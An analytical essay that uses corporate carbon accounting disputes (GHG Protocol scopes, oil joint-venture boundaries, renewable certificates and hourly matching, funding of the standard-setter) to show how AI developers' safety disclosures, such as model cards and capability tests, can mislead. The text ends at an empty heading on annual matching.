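# Lessons from corporate carbon accounting disputes for designing AI safety disclosures

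## How companies count carbon and how AI developers report on safety

Corporate carbon accounting is the practice of estimating the greenhouse gases that a company's activities release and publishing the result, usually once a year. AI safety disclosure is a newer practice in which companies that build advanced artificial intelligence publish what their systems can do, what could go wrong with them and what precautions they have taken. In both, the company that writes the disclosure also holds most of the information needed to judge it. Investors, customers and regulators still act on the figures because they mostly cannot measure for themselves. Companies and their critics have argued for more than twenty years over what carbon figures mean. AI disclosure in roughly its present form is only a few years old, so the carbon disputes are a reasonable place to look for mistakes that AI developers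 and lawmakers could still avoid.

### The carbon inventory

Most companies count carbon using the Greenhouse Gas (GHG) Protocol, a set of standards written by a partnership of the same name. Two non-profits, the World Resources Institute and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development, convened the partnership in 1998. Its foundational standard, *A Corporate Accounting and Reporting Standard*, first appeared in 2001. Companies still use the 2004 revision, along with later supplements on supply chains, purchased energy and land. According to GHG Protocol's *Corporate Accounting and Reporting Standard (Corporate Standard), Version 3.0 Standard Development Plan* (2026), over 22,000 companies disclosed environmental information through CDP, a disclosure platform, in 2025, up from fewer than 5,000 in 2014. The standards began as voluntary, but more than 40 jurisdictions are adopting,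 or have proposed to adopt, a financial reporting standard that requires emissions figures prepared under the 2004 text.

What a company produces under these rules is an inventory: a list of its emissions and their sources for the year, in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. Few companies measure gas as it leaves a chimney. They usually start from a record of activity, such as litres of diesel bought, and convert it:

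emissions = activity × emission factor × global warming potential

The emission factor is the average amount of a gas that one unit of the activity releases. The global warming potential is the warming effect of a tonne of that gas relative to a tonne of carbon dioxide. Methane's global warming potential is about 28 over a hundred years, so a company that leaks 10 tonnes of methane records roughly 280 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. This conversion lets a company add different gases together. The 2004 text covers six gases, and the GHG Protocol has since added a seventh, nitrogen trifluoride.

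The standard then sorts emissions into three scopes, according to who owns or controls the source. Scope 1 covers emissions from sources the company owns or controls, such as its delivery vans. Scope 2 covers emissions from generating the energy it buys, such as electricity for its shops. Scope 3 covers all other emissions along its chain of suppliers, products and investments. The furniture retailer IKEA surveyed its customers and calculated that their travel to and from its stores, which counts as scope 3, made up 66 percent of its emissions inventory.

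An example in the 2004 standard shows how the scopes fit together. A generator burns fuel, releases 20 tonnes of emissions and produces 100 megawatt-hours of electricity. It sells the power to a trader, who resells it to a utility. The utility loses 5 megawatt-hours in its wires and delivers 95 to an end user.

| Company | Scope 1 (tonnes) | Scope 2 (tonnes) | Scope 3 (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
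| Generator | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Trader | 0 | 0 | 0 (may list 20 separately, outside the scopes) |
| Utility | 0 | 1 | 19 |
| End user | 0 | 19 | 1 |

The same 20 tonnes appear once in each column. Adding up scope 1 across the four companies gives the correct total of 20 tonnes, while adding up all three scopes gives 60. The double counting between scopes is deliberate, because the scopes show each company which emissions it might influence, and several companies can influence the same tonne. The definitions prevent double counting within scope 1 or scope 2, provided that the companies define ownership in the same way.

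The 2004 standard requires companies to report scopes 1 and 2 and makes scope 3 optional. Companies must report scope 3 only if they also choose to follow the 2011 supplement, or if a law or reporting programme requires it.

### Five principles, and a missing one

Five principles govern the choices that the detailed rules leave open. Relevance means that the inventory should reflect the company's emissions and serve its users' decisions. Completeness means covering every source inside the chosen boundary, and disclosing and justifying anything left out. Consistency means using the same methods from year to year, so that a trend reflects a change in emissions. Transparency means stating assumptions openly and keeping a clear audit trail. Under the guidance, a third party with the same source data should be able to reach the same results. Accuracy means that estimates should not run systematically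 high or low, and that uncertainty should be reduced as far as is practicable.

The word "chosen" in the second of these matters because it lets a company fully satisfy completeness within a boundary it drew itself.

Comparability between companies is not among the five principles or the five objectives in the 2004 standard. The nearest objective is greater consistency and transparency among companies and programmes. The GHG Protocol warned that scope 3 results are a poor basis for comparing companies because each company can pick its own categories. The *Corporate Value Chain (Scope 3) Accounting and Reporting Standard*, the 2011 supplement, is intended for comparing a company with its own past and states that it was not designed for comparisons between companies.

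Readers compare companies, and investors have asked for figures that allow it. GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Revisions* (2025), a working draft from December, would add "more transparent and comparable reporting" to the standard's objectives. The technical working group considered making comparability a separate principle, but provisionally preferred to widen the consistency principle so that it also covers methods used across companies, "where relevant". The group based its reasoning on financial reporting, where consistency means applying the same methods to the same items, and comparability is the benefit to readers. It also conceded that perfect comparability may not be achievable, since companies that use the same methods still differ in sector, structure and geography.

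The new wording is soft and would probably change little on its own. The same draft's proposals to remove options look more consequential. They would make scope 3 reporting compulsory, let companies leave out at most 1 percent of scope 1 emissions and 1 percent of scope 2 emissions, strike the word "chosen" from the completeness principle, and drop one of the existing rules for assigning emissions to companies.

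None of this is settled. In July 2026 the GHG Protocol (2026) announced that it would merge its corporate standards with the corporate standard of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The merger delayed the timetable by about a year. A draft for public consultation is now due in the second quarter of 2027, and publication in the fourth quarter of 2028. The current objectives listed in the July plan do not include comparability, though the GHG Protocol will consider refining them as the work goes on.

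### What frontier developers publish

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They have no counterpart to the GHG Protocol and no common unit for adding up risk. Their safety reporting grew out of research habits, voluntary promises and, more recently, law.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to organise the field. The paper, written partly by researchers at Google DeepMind, gave three reasons for reporting: to make people aware of the risks, to push developers towards better practice, and to give governments enough information to regulate sensibly. It proposed that developers share details of training runs only with governments. Test results, incidents and safeguards would also go to independent experts, and to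 other developers if they contributed information of their own. Much of the information it recommended reporting was therefore not intended for the public.

AI developers now publish most of their safety information in four kinds of document. The most familiar is the model card, which a developer normally issues when it releases a model. It describes the model's tests, limits and safeguards, and longer versions are called system cards. Much of the safety content consists of capability evaluations, which test whether the model can do something dangerous or useful, such as breaking into a computer network. Kolt and colleagues noted that the developers of GPT-4, Claude 3, Llama 2 and Gemini were publishing some of this material by 2024.

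A safety framework is a standing policy that a developer applies across successive models. In it, the developer states in advance which capabilities it would treat as dangerous, how it will test for them, and what precautions it will take if a model has them. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. Writing the policy first is meant to let outsiders compare later decisions with earlier commitments, which works only if they can see when the developer has changed those commitments.

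In a risk report, the developer argues that the risk from its models is acceptable and sets out the evidence. A model card can list dozens of test results without interpreting them, but a risk report has to reach a conclusion, so critics can challenge the reasoning as well as the numbers.

Incident reports cover events in which an AI system caused serious harm or came close to it, or in which a safeguard failed. As with accident reporting in aviation, the purpose is to let others learn from a failure before they repeat it. Near misses matter for this, but public collections have tended to lack them. Kolt and colleagues pointed to the AI Incident Database, which held more than 2,000 reports when they wrote but covered only tangible harms from systems already in use.

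Three sets of rules now turn parts of this practice into a duty. Their status in December 2026 is as follows:

- California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, and it obliges large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, report on new models and notify the state of critical incidents.
- New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, imposes broadly similar duties but does not take effect until 1 January 2027.
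- The European Union's AI Act has placed duties on providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, with enforcement powers for the European Commission from 2 August 2026; a voluntary Code of Practice gives developers one way to show that they comply.

### Where a reported figure can part from the facts

An emissions figure in a company's carbon inventory and a test score in an AI model card both depend on decisions about what to cover, how to turn observations into a number, which observations to use, and who reviews the result. Each of these decisions can make the number misleading, often without anyone stating anything false.

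The reporting boundary is the rule that decides which operations, or which AI models and uses, a disclosure covers. DHL Express Nordic, a haulage company, supplied a case study for the 2004 standard. Its own sources released 7,265 tonnes of carbon dioxide, its purchased electricity accounted for 52 tonnes, and the outside firms that carried most of its goods released 327,634 tonnes. DHL chose to report all of it. The standard's two compulsory scopes covered only the first two figures, so DHL could have reported 7,317 tonnes, about 2 percent of the full total, and still complied. An AI developer has a similar choice when it sells one model while its own staff use a stronger, unreleased one. A model card for the model it sells may be accurate and still leave out the system that poses the greater risk.

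Method is the procedure that turns observations into a figure. The engineering company ABB estimated the lifetime emissions of an electric motor drive by multiplying its expected years and hours of use by the average emission factor for electricity in OECD countries, a group of mostly wealthy economies. A drive in a factory that runs on hydropower therefore gets the same figure as one on a coal-heavy grid. For a company's own electricity, the standards ask for two totals, calculated by different methods. In AI testing, the number of attempts can affect the result as much as the model does. Suppose a model breaks into a test network on 20 percent of its attempts, and each attempt is independent. A developer that allows one attempt reports 20 percent, while one that allows ten and counts a success if any of them works reports 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent.

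A sound accounting method can still give misleading results if the data are poor. The World Resources Institute, one of the two bodies behind the GHG Protocol, uses an annual survey to count its employees' commuting in its own inventory. In the first two years only 48 percent of its staff took part, but a shorter web questionnaire later raised participation to 88 percent. At the lower rate, the accuracy of the commuting figure depended heavily on whether respondents travelled like the rest of the staff, which the calculation could not show. A similar problem might arise in a test of how often an AI model refuses dangerous requests. If the developer had trained the model on the test requests or close copies of them, the refusal rate, though correct for the test, would be too high for the requests that users actually send.

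In its 2004 standard, the GHG Protocol aimed to make inventories verifiable, but it did not specify how verifiers should do the work, and it expected that scope 3 figures would often be hard to verify. Two companies can therefore both describe their inventories as verified after very different amounts of scrutiny. A verifier also tends to take earlier decisions as given, including where the boundary was drawn. A verifier who had confirmed a total of 7,317 tonnes for DHL would have confirmed the sums inside the boundary, and a reader could easily have taken that as approval of the boundary too. Outside testers of AI models can be in the same position. If a developer gives them a few days with a model, through the same interface that customers use, they can truthfully state that they found no dangerous capability. How reassuring that is depends on how long they had, what tools they used and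 whether the safeguards were switched on, and a single sentence in a model card may leave out all of these details.

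## Which operations an oil company counts as its own

An oil company often owns only part of an oil field. Several partners share the cost and the risk, one of them usually runs the site, and each takes a share of the oil. Before the company can add up its scope 1 emissions, it has to decide which fields count as its own. The GHG Protocol calls the result the organisational boundary, and its 2004 standard allows three ways of drawing it:

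- Under equity share, the company counts a percentage of each operation's emissions equal to the percentage it owns.
- Under operational control, it counts all the emissions of any operation where it, or a subsidiary, has full authority over how the site runs, and none from the others. In practice these are often the sites for which it holds the operating licence.
- Under financial control, it counts all the emissions of any operation whose financial and operating policies it can direct for its own economic benefit, and none from the others. A company can have this kind of control with less than half the shares.

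The company must disclose its choice. According to the Exponential Roadmap Initiative's summary of the rules, *GHGP Corporate Standard Requirements* (2025), it must also apply that choice at every level of the organisation, including joint operations with state-owned partners, so it cannot pick a different approach for each field.

### Three totals for three fields

An invented oil company has stakes in three fields. It consolidates Field A, which means its group accounts include all of the field's revenues, costs, assets and debts. Fields B and C are investments it does not financially control, either alone or jointly with others. Emissions are in kilotonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent.

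| Field | Emissions | Company's position | Equity share | Operational control | Financial control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | Owns 60%, operates, consolidates | 60 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 400 | Owns 45%, does neither | 180 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 50 | Owns 30%, operates, does not consolidate | 15 | 50 | 0 |
| Scope 1 total | 550 | | 255 | 150 | 100 |

All three totals comply with the standard, and the largest is more than two and a half times the smallest. Most of the gap comes from Field B, the dirtiest of the three fields, which counts toward scope 1 only under the equity share approach. Under either control approach, the company's share of Field B's emissions belongs in scope 3, as an investment. Scope 3 reporting is still optional, so the company may leave those emissions out.

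When partners choose different approaches, some emissions can also be counted twice or left out. If the company uses operational control and the other owner of Field A uses equity share, the company counts 100 kilotonnes and the other owner counts 40, for a total of 140 from a field that emits 100. If the company uses financial control for Field C and its partners use operational control, no owner includes the field in scope 1, although all of them have followed the rules.

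Under operational control, the company could also let a partner run Field C while keeping its 30 percent stake. Its scope 1 total would fall from 150 to 100, even though the wells would release as much gas as before.

### Joint ventures outside the targets

*Joint Action*, Douglas's report for the US environmental group Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), estimates how much of the industry is in the position of Field B. It covers seven large listed companies: bp, Chevron, ConocoPhillips, Eni, ExxonMobil, Shell and TotalEnergies. On average, 50 percent of their 2021 production came from joint ventures that another company operated, ranging from 27 percent at ConocoPhillips to 68 percent at TotalEnergies. EDF's announcement of the report, *Half of Oil Majors' Production Not Subject to Their Climate Targets*, stressed that the companies' methane targets apply only to the assets they operate, so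 the targets exclude about half of their production.

EDF took its data from Rystad Energy, a consultancy that estimates each field's output from company and government reports and fills gaps with its own models. EDF then credited each company with its ownership share of that output, so a company that owned 10.2 percent of a field was credited with 10.2 percent of its oil and gas.

The 50 percent is therefore a share of production, and the share of emissions could be higher or lower. There is some reason to suspect it is higher. Nearly three quarters of the non-operated production was in regions where, in EDF's judgement, regulators are weaker and state-owned oil companies dominate. The Middle East and Africa accounted for a little under half of the non-operated production, and for half of the gas flared worldwide (burned off at the well instead of sold). But this regional correlation does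 not show that the majors' own ventures flare more than their neighbours.

A second estimate does cover emissions. Inside Climate News' *Not All Companies Disclose Emissions From Their Investments, and That’s a Problem* describes a study by Clarity AI, which sells environmental data to investors. Using satellite data on oil fields, Clarity AI calculated that a portfolio of the 20 largest oil and gas companies would have a 24 percent larger carbon footprint if it included emissions linked to their investments. It also found that 90 percent of the largest companies did not report emissions from such partnerships as their own. The 24 percent figure and EDF's 50 percent figure measure different things, so neither confirms the other, but both suggest that the omission is large.

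The Karachaganak gas field in Kazakhstan, one of EDF's case studies, shows how responsibility can disappear. Shell and Eni each own 29.25 percent, Chevron 18 percent, Lukoil 13.5 percent and the Kazakh state company KazMunayGas 10 percent. A separate company was formed to operate the field, so all five owners are non-operating partners. The operating company publishes some environmental figures, including carbon dioxide per tonne of production, but EDF found no public strategy for reducing methane.

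### What the companies say

bp set out its position in a foreword to an earlier study, Environmental Defense Fund's *Emission Omission* (2020), written with the investment firm Rockefeller Asset Management. The company had just promised to bring methane emissions down to 0.20 percent of the gas it sold from its operated assets by 2025. It acknowledged that ventures run by others made up a significant part of its production, and said that it would try to persuade those partners to adopt the same target. It did not offer to extend its own.

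ExxonMobil declined to comment on the Clarity AI study, according to Inside Climate News, and the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's US lobby group, replied without addressing indirect emissions. ExxonMobil's 2024 climate report had objected to holding suppliers accountable for their customers' emissions: "When everybody is responsible, nobody is responsible." That objection is reasonable for a motorist's exhaust but carries less weight for a field where the company owns 45 percent and takes 45 percent of the output.

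The better defence of operational control is practical, since the operator decides when to repair a valve and has the records. Neetin Gulati of the consultancy Ankura, who contributed a chapter to *Joint Action*, noted that a minority partner usually cannot act alone, because it owns a percentage of the venture rather than any particular piece of equipment. Gulati also argued that partners have leverage at certain moments, especially when they negotiate the original agreement or its renewal.

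It is doubtful that oil companies have made much use of their influence over the fields they own a share of but don't operate. The Environmental Defense Fund cited an estimate that non-operated assets made up about 40 percent of the largest companies' production but occupied only 1 percent of their workforce. The same study put the non-operated share of Total's 2018 revenue at 65 percent. Investors already see the income from these fields in the company's results, so it seems fair for them to see the emissions too, even if the company cannot cut them alone.

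### Selling a field

Selling a field removes it from the inventory more completely than changing its operator does. If the invented company sold Field A, its total would drop from 150 to 50 kilotonnes under operational control and from 100 to zero under financial control. The field would still emit 100 kilotonnes. If the buyer published no inventory, those emissions would also disappear from public view.

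EDF calls these transferred emissions. Many potential owners disclose less than the majors. State-owned companies produce half of the world's oil and gas, and few of them face pressure from outside shareholders. According to Douglas, little is known about how they manage and disclose emissions from their operations. EDF proposes writing climate duties into a joint venture's agreements so that the duties still apply after a change of owner.

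The 2004 standard requires a company to recalculate emissions for its base year, the earlier year against which it measures progress, after a significant sale or purchase. Suppose the invented company had emitted 150 kilotonnes in its base year and then sold Field A. It would restate its base-year emissions as 50 kilotonnes, so the sale would no longer look like a 67 percent cut. This corrects the company's trend but does not require the buyer to report the field's emissions.

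The details are under dispute. According to GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Meeting Minutes* (2026) for 4 August, a member of the technical working group asked whether a company should net a purchase against a sale when it tests whether the change is significant enough to restate its base-year emissions. The subgroup working on the topic had not considered this. For example, a company with base-year emissions of 1,000 kilotonnes and a 5 percent threshold for restatement might sell a field that emits 100 kilotonnes and buy one that emits 60. With netting, the change is 40 kilotonnes, which is below the threshold, so the company would keep its base year unchanged and report a 4 percent reduction even though neither field emitted any less. Another member pointed out that, under guidance for international financial reporting standards, companies should not restate past emissions after such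 deals, which would let them report the whole sale as progress.

### Fewer options in the draft revision

The working draft that GHG Protocol released in December 2025 would drop equity share from the three approaches and recommend financial control over operational control. It would also simplify the definition of financial control, so that the boundary includes whatever a company consolidates in its financial statements. Companies could still choose operational control, but they would have to disclose their reasons, which should include a comparison of what each approach would bring inside the boundary. The independent board that decides on the standard's content backed the package by 11 votes to none in October 2025, though five of the eleven wanted minor edits.

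The GHG Protocol argues for dropping equity share partly because hardly any companies use it. Only 2 percent of the companies that publicly disclosed emissions to CDP in 2023 had chosen it. That figure covers all industries, so it is weak evidence about oil and gas, where part-ownership matters most. The GHG Protocol also argues that nothing would be lost, because scope 3 would become compulsory and a company would report, in category 15 of scope 3, its share of emissions from any investment it does not control.

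For the invented company, the recommended approach gives a scope 1 total of 100 kilotonnes. The company's shares of emissions from Fields B and C, 180 and 15 kilotonnes, go into scope 3. This discloses more than many companies do today, but it puts most of these emissions in scope 3, the part of the inventory that readers check least.

In GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Meeting Minutes* (2026) for 16 July, several working group members warned that emissions could move out of scopes 1 and 2 into scope 3 categories that receive less scrutiny. One noted that a company might lower its reported scope 1 and 2 emissions simply by leasing equipment it used to own. The group's secretariat accepted that emissions reported as investments may be less prominent.

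Under a safeguard in the draft, the company should separately report emissions from operations it runs but does not consolidate, such as Field C, where this would help give a fair picture. By July 2026 the proposed text had narrowed the safeguard to scope 1 and 2 emissions and placed them outside the inventory total, where Field C's 50 kilotonnes would appear. In the final poll, 29 of 49 members fully supported the wording, 9 wanted minor edits and 7 opposed it. One member had objected that an earlier version, which applied when financial control failed to give a fair picture, was more objective and easier to audit.

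The draft would also redefine operational control as the practical ability to direct a site's activities, regardless of who has formal authority. Where several parties are involved, the one with the most power would count the emissions. This might bring a venture like Karachaganak into a company's inventory, but it is not obvious which company's, because two partners hold 29.25 percent each.

GHG Protocol's main reason for keeping a choice of methods is that other rules already differ. The international climate reporting standard, IFRS S2, lets companies choose between equity share and control, while the European standard prescribed financial control when the draft appeared and was under revision. If GHG Protocol required a single method, some companies might have to prepare one inventory for it and another for their regulator. Companies also use inventories to manage emissions, and an inventory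 of the sites they run is often the most useful for that.

These are good reasons to let companies calculate more than one total, but weaker reasons to let readers see only one. The working group considered recommending that companies report separately under both control approaches, which would have shown 100 and 150 side by side for the invented company, but it preferred the ranked version. The extra work may be part of the reason, since one member with experience of both approaches described frequent reclassification between scopes and a heavier data burden.

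As of August 2026, the two control approaches were still in place and the treatment of leased assets was unsettled. The final poll on three ways of handling leases split 14, 11 and 16, with 8 abstentions. A task force was due to bring a proposal to the full group in the autumn, before the public consultation planned for 2027.

### How much a company may leave out

A company can also omit emissions sources inside its boundary. The 2004 standard requires the company to disclose and justify each exclusion, but sets no numerical limit on how much it can leave out. Its guidance advises against a minimum threshold for including a source, partly because a company would have to estimate the source's emissions anyway to prove that they were small enough to ignore.

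The December 2025 draft reverses that advice. Besides the 1 percent limits on scopes 1 and 2, it would let a company exclude at most 5 percent of the scope 3 emissions it is required to report. The company would have to quantify its total emissions, by any method it chose, to show that it was within the limits. The working group also considered limits of 0.5, 2 and 5 percent for scopes 1 and 2, and a ban on exclusions. It settled on 1 percent partly because most companies that disclosed exclusions to CDP already used that figure.

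Some members of the standards board objected that if a company has to estimate everything, it could presumably report everything. The board was less united here, voting 9 to 2. GHG Protocol replied that under a 100 percent rule, anyone doing assurance, the independent review of the inventory, would have to conclude that a company had broken the standard if it left out a single source, however small. A 1 percent allowance gives the company and its reviewer a workable test. It also lets the company keep very rough estimates of minor sources out of its published figures.

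The reply is partly persuasive, since no large company can find every source. But the test depends on an accurate estimate of the total. A leak that nobody knows about is missing from both the exclusions and the total, so the company will appear to comply.

The scope 3 limit is also weak for oil companies because their scope 3 emissions are so large. Suppose the invented company's scope 3 total is 6,000 kilotonnes, mostly from customers burning its products. The 5 percent limit would then be 300 kilotonnes. The draft lets a company exclude an entire scope 3 category if it stays within the limit, so the company could leave out the 195 kilotonnes from Fields B and C if it disclosed and justified the omission. That would weaken the main argument for abolishing equity share, which was that these emissions would still appear in scope 3.

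Under financial control, the 1 percent limit on scope 1 would allow the company to leave out 1 kilotonne, but its choice between the two remaining approaches changes the scope 1 total by 50 kilotonnes.

A company's choice of which operations to count can change its reported total far more than omissions within those operations. A disclosure rule should either specify which operations count or require the company to publish an estimate of what it excluded next to the total.

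## Clean-electricity certificates and the two totals for one power bill

Scope 2 covers purchased electricity. A company knows from its bills how many megawatt-hours it used, so disputes are usually over the emission factor. The company could use the average for the grid that supplies its sites or a figure, often zero, that reflects the contracts it has signed. The GHG Protocol's 2015 *Scope 2 Guidance* requires companies to report both totals wherever contract information exists. But it lets them choose which total to use for their emission targets, so they can measure their progress by the more flattering one.

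### How the two methods work

The location-based method gives every customer on a grid the same emission rate:

location-based total = electricity used × average rate for the grid

The market-based method depends on certificates. A generator receives one renewable energy certificate for each megawatt-hour of renewable electricity it feeds into the grid, and it can sell the certificate with the power or separately. Electricity from different sources mixes on the grid, so no customer can draw only a wind farm's output. The buyer of a certificate gets the sole right to claim the megawatt-hour for which it was issued.

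market-based total = covered use × certificate's rate + uncovered use × residual rate

The certificate's rate is usually zero. The residual rate applies to the residual mix, the electricity left on the grid after subtracting everything certificate buyers have claimed.

Suppose a company uses 100 gigawatt-hours (100,000 megawatt-hours) a year on a grid that generates 900 gigawatt-hours and releases 360,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The average rate is 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour, so the company's location-based total is 40,000 tonnes. If it buys 100,000 certificates from wind and solar farms on that grid, its market-based total is zero. The power stations still release 360,000 tonnes, and market-based accounting assigns all of it to the 800 gigawatt-hours that other customers use. If nobody else buys certificates, the residual rate is 0.45 tonnes per megawatt-hour.

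The totals add up correctly only if the other customers use the residual rate. Bjørn, Gebara and Brander (2025) note that companies often use the grid average because no residual rate is available. In the example, the customers' totals would then add up to 320,000 tonnes, and 40,000 tonnes would be missing from every inventory. The two rates can differ widely. In 2022, Norway's average was 7 grams per kilowatt-hour and its residual rate was 502, because Norwegian hydropower plants sell so many certificates to companies elsewhere. A Norwegian company that used 100 gigawatt-hours without certificates would report 700 tonnes at the average rate and 50,200 at the residual rate.

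Certificates currently only have to come from the same year as the consumption. If the invented company runs day and night, its wind and solar farms might cover only 60 percent of its use in an hour-by-hour comparison. Under an hourly rule, it would count the other 40,000 megawatt-hours at the residual rate, assumed here to stay at 0.45.

| Method | Calculation | Total (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Location-based | 100,000 × 0.4 | 40,000 |
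| Market-based, matched over the year | 100,000 × 0 | 0 |
| Market-based, matched by the hour | 60,000 × 0 + 40,000 × 0.45 | 18,000 |

### What the buyer pays for

A certificate can also come from far away. The Irish Times' *Amazon, Meta and Big Tech’s bid to rewrite the rules* (2024), a Financial Times investigation, gave the example of a data centre in Virginia that runs at night on coal and gas. Its owner can cancel those emissions with certificates from daytime solar power in Nevada.

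Even a certificate from the right place and hour may not add any clean power, because the generator might have produced the same amount without the sale. Carbon accountants say such a certificate lacks additionality. Low prices give some reason to doubt that certificate sales lead to more clean power. The trading firm STX Group estimated that a US certificate for the following year had cost under $5 on average since at least 2022. At that price, the invented company could remove 40,000 tonnes from its market-based total for less than $500,000, or under $12.50 a tonne. Many of the Norwegian hydropower plants that sell certificates were also running long before the certificate market existed.

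A power purchase agreement is a much larger commitment. The company contracts to buy electricity and certificates from a particular project, typically for ten years or more. In a virtual agreement, it takes no power and settles the difference between a fixed price and the market price in cash. Either way, as the Greenhouse Gas Management Institute's *Hourly Matching Claims for Scope 2 Reporting* explains, the buyer takes on the risk of changing energy prices, which makes the project more attractive to investors. That can decide whether the project gets built. Yet the market-based total counts a megawatt-hour as zero emissions whether it is covered by such a contract or by a $5 certificate from an old dam.

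### How much of the reported progress depends on certificates

In 2022, Bjørn, Matthews and colleagues examined 115 companies whose emission targets the Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi) had approved as consistent with the Paris Agreement. From 2015 to 2019, the companies reported a 31 percent cut in emissions from purchased energy. Without the certificates that had probably not led to any new renewable generation, the cut was about 10 percent. This lowers the average annual cut from almost 8 percent to 2.5 percent, below SBTi's 4.2 percent minimum for a target in line with 1.5°C of warming.

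Most of the remaining 10 percent came from grids getting cleaner, while the companies' own electricity use rose. The estimate depends on a judgement about which certificates affect investment. The researchers counted those from power purchase agreements and excluded the others, because earlier research had found certificate prices too low and too uncertain to influence it.

In a later study, *Up to half of companies would be behind on their climate targets*, Bjørn, Lund and Brander (2025) recalculated the market-based emissions of 206 companies under three stricter rules, which restricted certificates by the generator's distance, its age and whether the company had bought them through a power purchase agreement. Under all three rules, the companies' combined emissions cut between their base year, typically 2019, and 2022 fell only from 21 to 17 percent, but the share of companies behind on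 their targets rose from 28 to 50 percent.

Both results can hold because the combined cut gives most weight to the largest emitters, while the share of companies behind target counts each company equally. Suppose one company has base-year emissions of 800 kilotonnes and four have 50 each, and all aim for a 15 percent cut. The large company reports a 20 percent cut and the small ones report 25 percent, so the combined cut is 21 percent and all five are on track. If stricter rules remove the cuts reported by two of the small companies, the combined cut falls only to 18.5 percent, but two of the five companies are now behind target.

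Stricter rules also raise reported emissions in the base year. A company that relied on weak certificates throughout would report higher totals in both years, and its percentage cut might hardly change. A few companies in the study would show more progress, because they had replaced certificates that would fail the new rules with ones that would pass. This probably explains some of the difference from the 2022 study, whose base year was the year the market-based method took effect.

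The press has tended to compare the two totals directly. A 2024 Guardian article put data-centre emissions at "probably 662%" above what large technology companies claimed. It compared location-based with market-based figures from 2020 to 2022 for data centres owned by Google, Microsoft, Meta and Apple. The article appears in *Renewable energy purchasing*, University of Edinburgh Business School's list of research and coverage critical of certificates.

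The gap between the two totals is real, but a percentage is a poor way to measure it. If the invented company bought certificates for 90 percent of its use, its location-based total would be 789 percent higher than its market-based one. At 99 percent coverage it would be 8,789 percent higher, even though the power stations would have released the same amount of gas. The Financial Times reported Meta's 2022 totals as 3.9 million tonnes location-based and 273 tonnes market-based, a ratio of more than 14,000 to one. The location-based total is also an incomplete account of a company's effect on emissions, because it gives no special credit to a company whose contract paid for a new wind farm.

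### The proposal to match by hour and by grid

The GHG Protocol began revising its scope 2 rules in 2022. According to GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026), scope 2 has its own working group of about 45 experts, which sends its drafts to the same independent board that decides on the corporate standard. The working group and the board judge each option by its integrity, its support for ambitious climate action, its fit with other reporting rules and its feasibility.

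In July 2025 the board approved a package for public consultation. Two changes to the market-based method caused most of the dispute:

- Hourly matching would require large organisations to use certificates from the same hour as their consumption. The 2015 rule says only "as close as possible".
- Deliverability would require the certificates to come from a grid region that could plausibly supply the company's sites. The present market boundary can take in the whole European Union, or the United States and Canada together.

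GHG Protocol's *Upcoming Scope 2 Public Consultation* described several concessions. Smaller users could keep annual matching. An initial analysis suggested that this would exempt most companies that report to CDP, while the hourly requirement would still cover the vast majority of the electricity. A company without hourly data could estimate its use from a standard profile or spread the year's consumption evenly over all hours. A legacy clause would protect contracts signed under the old rules.

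The package also included a fix for the 40,000 tonnes that went missing in the example. A company with no residual rate available would have to count its uncovered electricity at a fossil-fuel rate instead of the grid average. But the package did not require certificates to come from new projects, so an old dam could still supply valid ones if it was on the right grid and running at the right hour.

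### Who supported it

Google had proposed matching by grid and time of day in March 2023, and Microsoft supported moving in that direction without endorsing a specific plan. Portfolio Institutional's *Emissions reporting must line up with reality, say investors* reported that a group of investors, including Nordea Asset Management and Union Investment, backed the changes.

Amazon and Meta belong to the Emissions First Partnership, a lobby group that instead wanted companies to be able to buy certificates anywhere and earn more credit for those from dirtier grids. Opposition to the stricter rules later spread well beyond technology companies. In April 2026, more than 60 companies, including Apple, General Motors, FedEx and Patagonia, asked for them to be optional (Insurance Journal, *Apple, Amazon Push Back on Stricter Emissions Reporting Rules*, 2026).

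The consultation ran from October 2025 to January 2026 and drew nearly 1,100 responses from 56 countries. GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Summary* (2026) breaks down the ratings by type of respondent. The table below gives the percentage in favour, then the percentage who expressed low or no support. The rest were neutral.

| Respondents | Hourly matching: for / against | Deliverability: for / against |
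|---|---|---|
| Companies | 12 / 82 | 19 / 71 |
| Industry groups | 12 / 82 | 13 / 71 |
| Energy suppliers and utilities | 26 / 62 | 29 / 61 |
| Consultants | 33 / 59 | 48 / 41 |
| Universities and researchers | 48 / 45 | 46 / 39 |
| Non-profit groups | 49 / 45 | 55 / 36 |
| Government institutions | 21 / 71 | 73 / 0 |
| Data and software providers | 81 / 19 | 80 / 15 |
| All respondents | 22 / 70 | 30 / 59 |

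The overall result mostly reflects who replied. Companies, which would bear the cost of hourly matching, gave 429 of the 909 ratings on it. The strongest supporters, data and software providers, stand to sell the hourly data. Some groups were also very small, with only 11 government institutions rating deliverability. The even split among researchers and non-profit groups is more informative, because it suggests the disagreement isn't only about money.

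### Who pays the standard-setter

Several of the companies in this dispute also help fund the GHG Protocol. GHG Protocol's *Funders* lists Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce as current funders, and Amazon as a recent one. The Bezos Earth Fund, the philanthropy of Amazon's founder, gave $9.25 million in 2023. The Financial Times found that Amazon and Meta had paid for research that supported their position and had sent staff to a closed meeting with academics in June 2024 to argue for flexible rules.

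Amazon said it funds independent research to bring in different points of view, and the Bezos Earth Fund said it did not want to influence the outcome. The GHG Protocol said funders get no special access. In 2024, its lawyers were still considering whether past donors should face a cooling-off period.

There is no direct evidence that the money changed a decision. Funders were on both sides, and the board put hourly matching out to consultation against the wishes of Amazon and Meta. But a standard-setter that depends on money from the companies it sets rules for will find it hard to prove its independence, whatever it decides.

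### The case for annual matching

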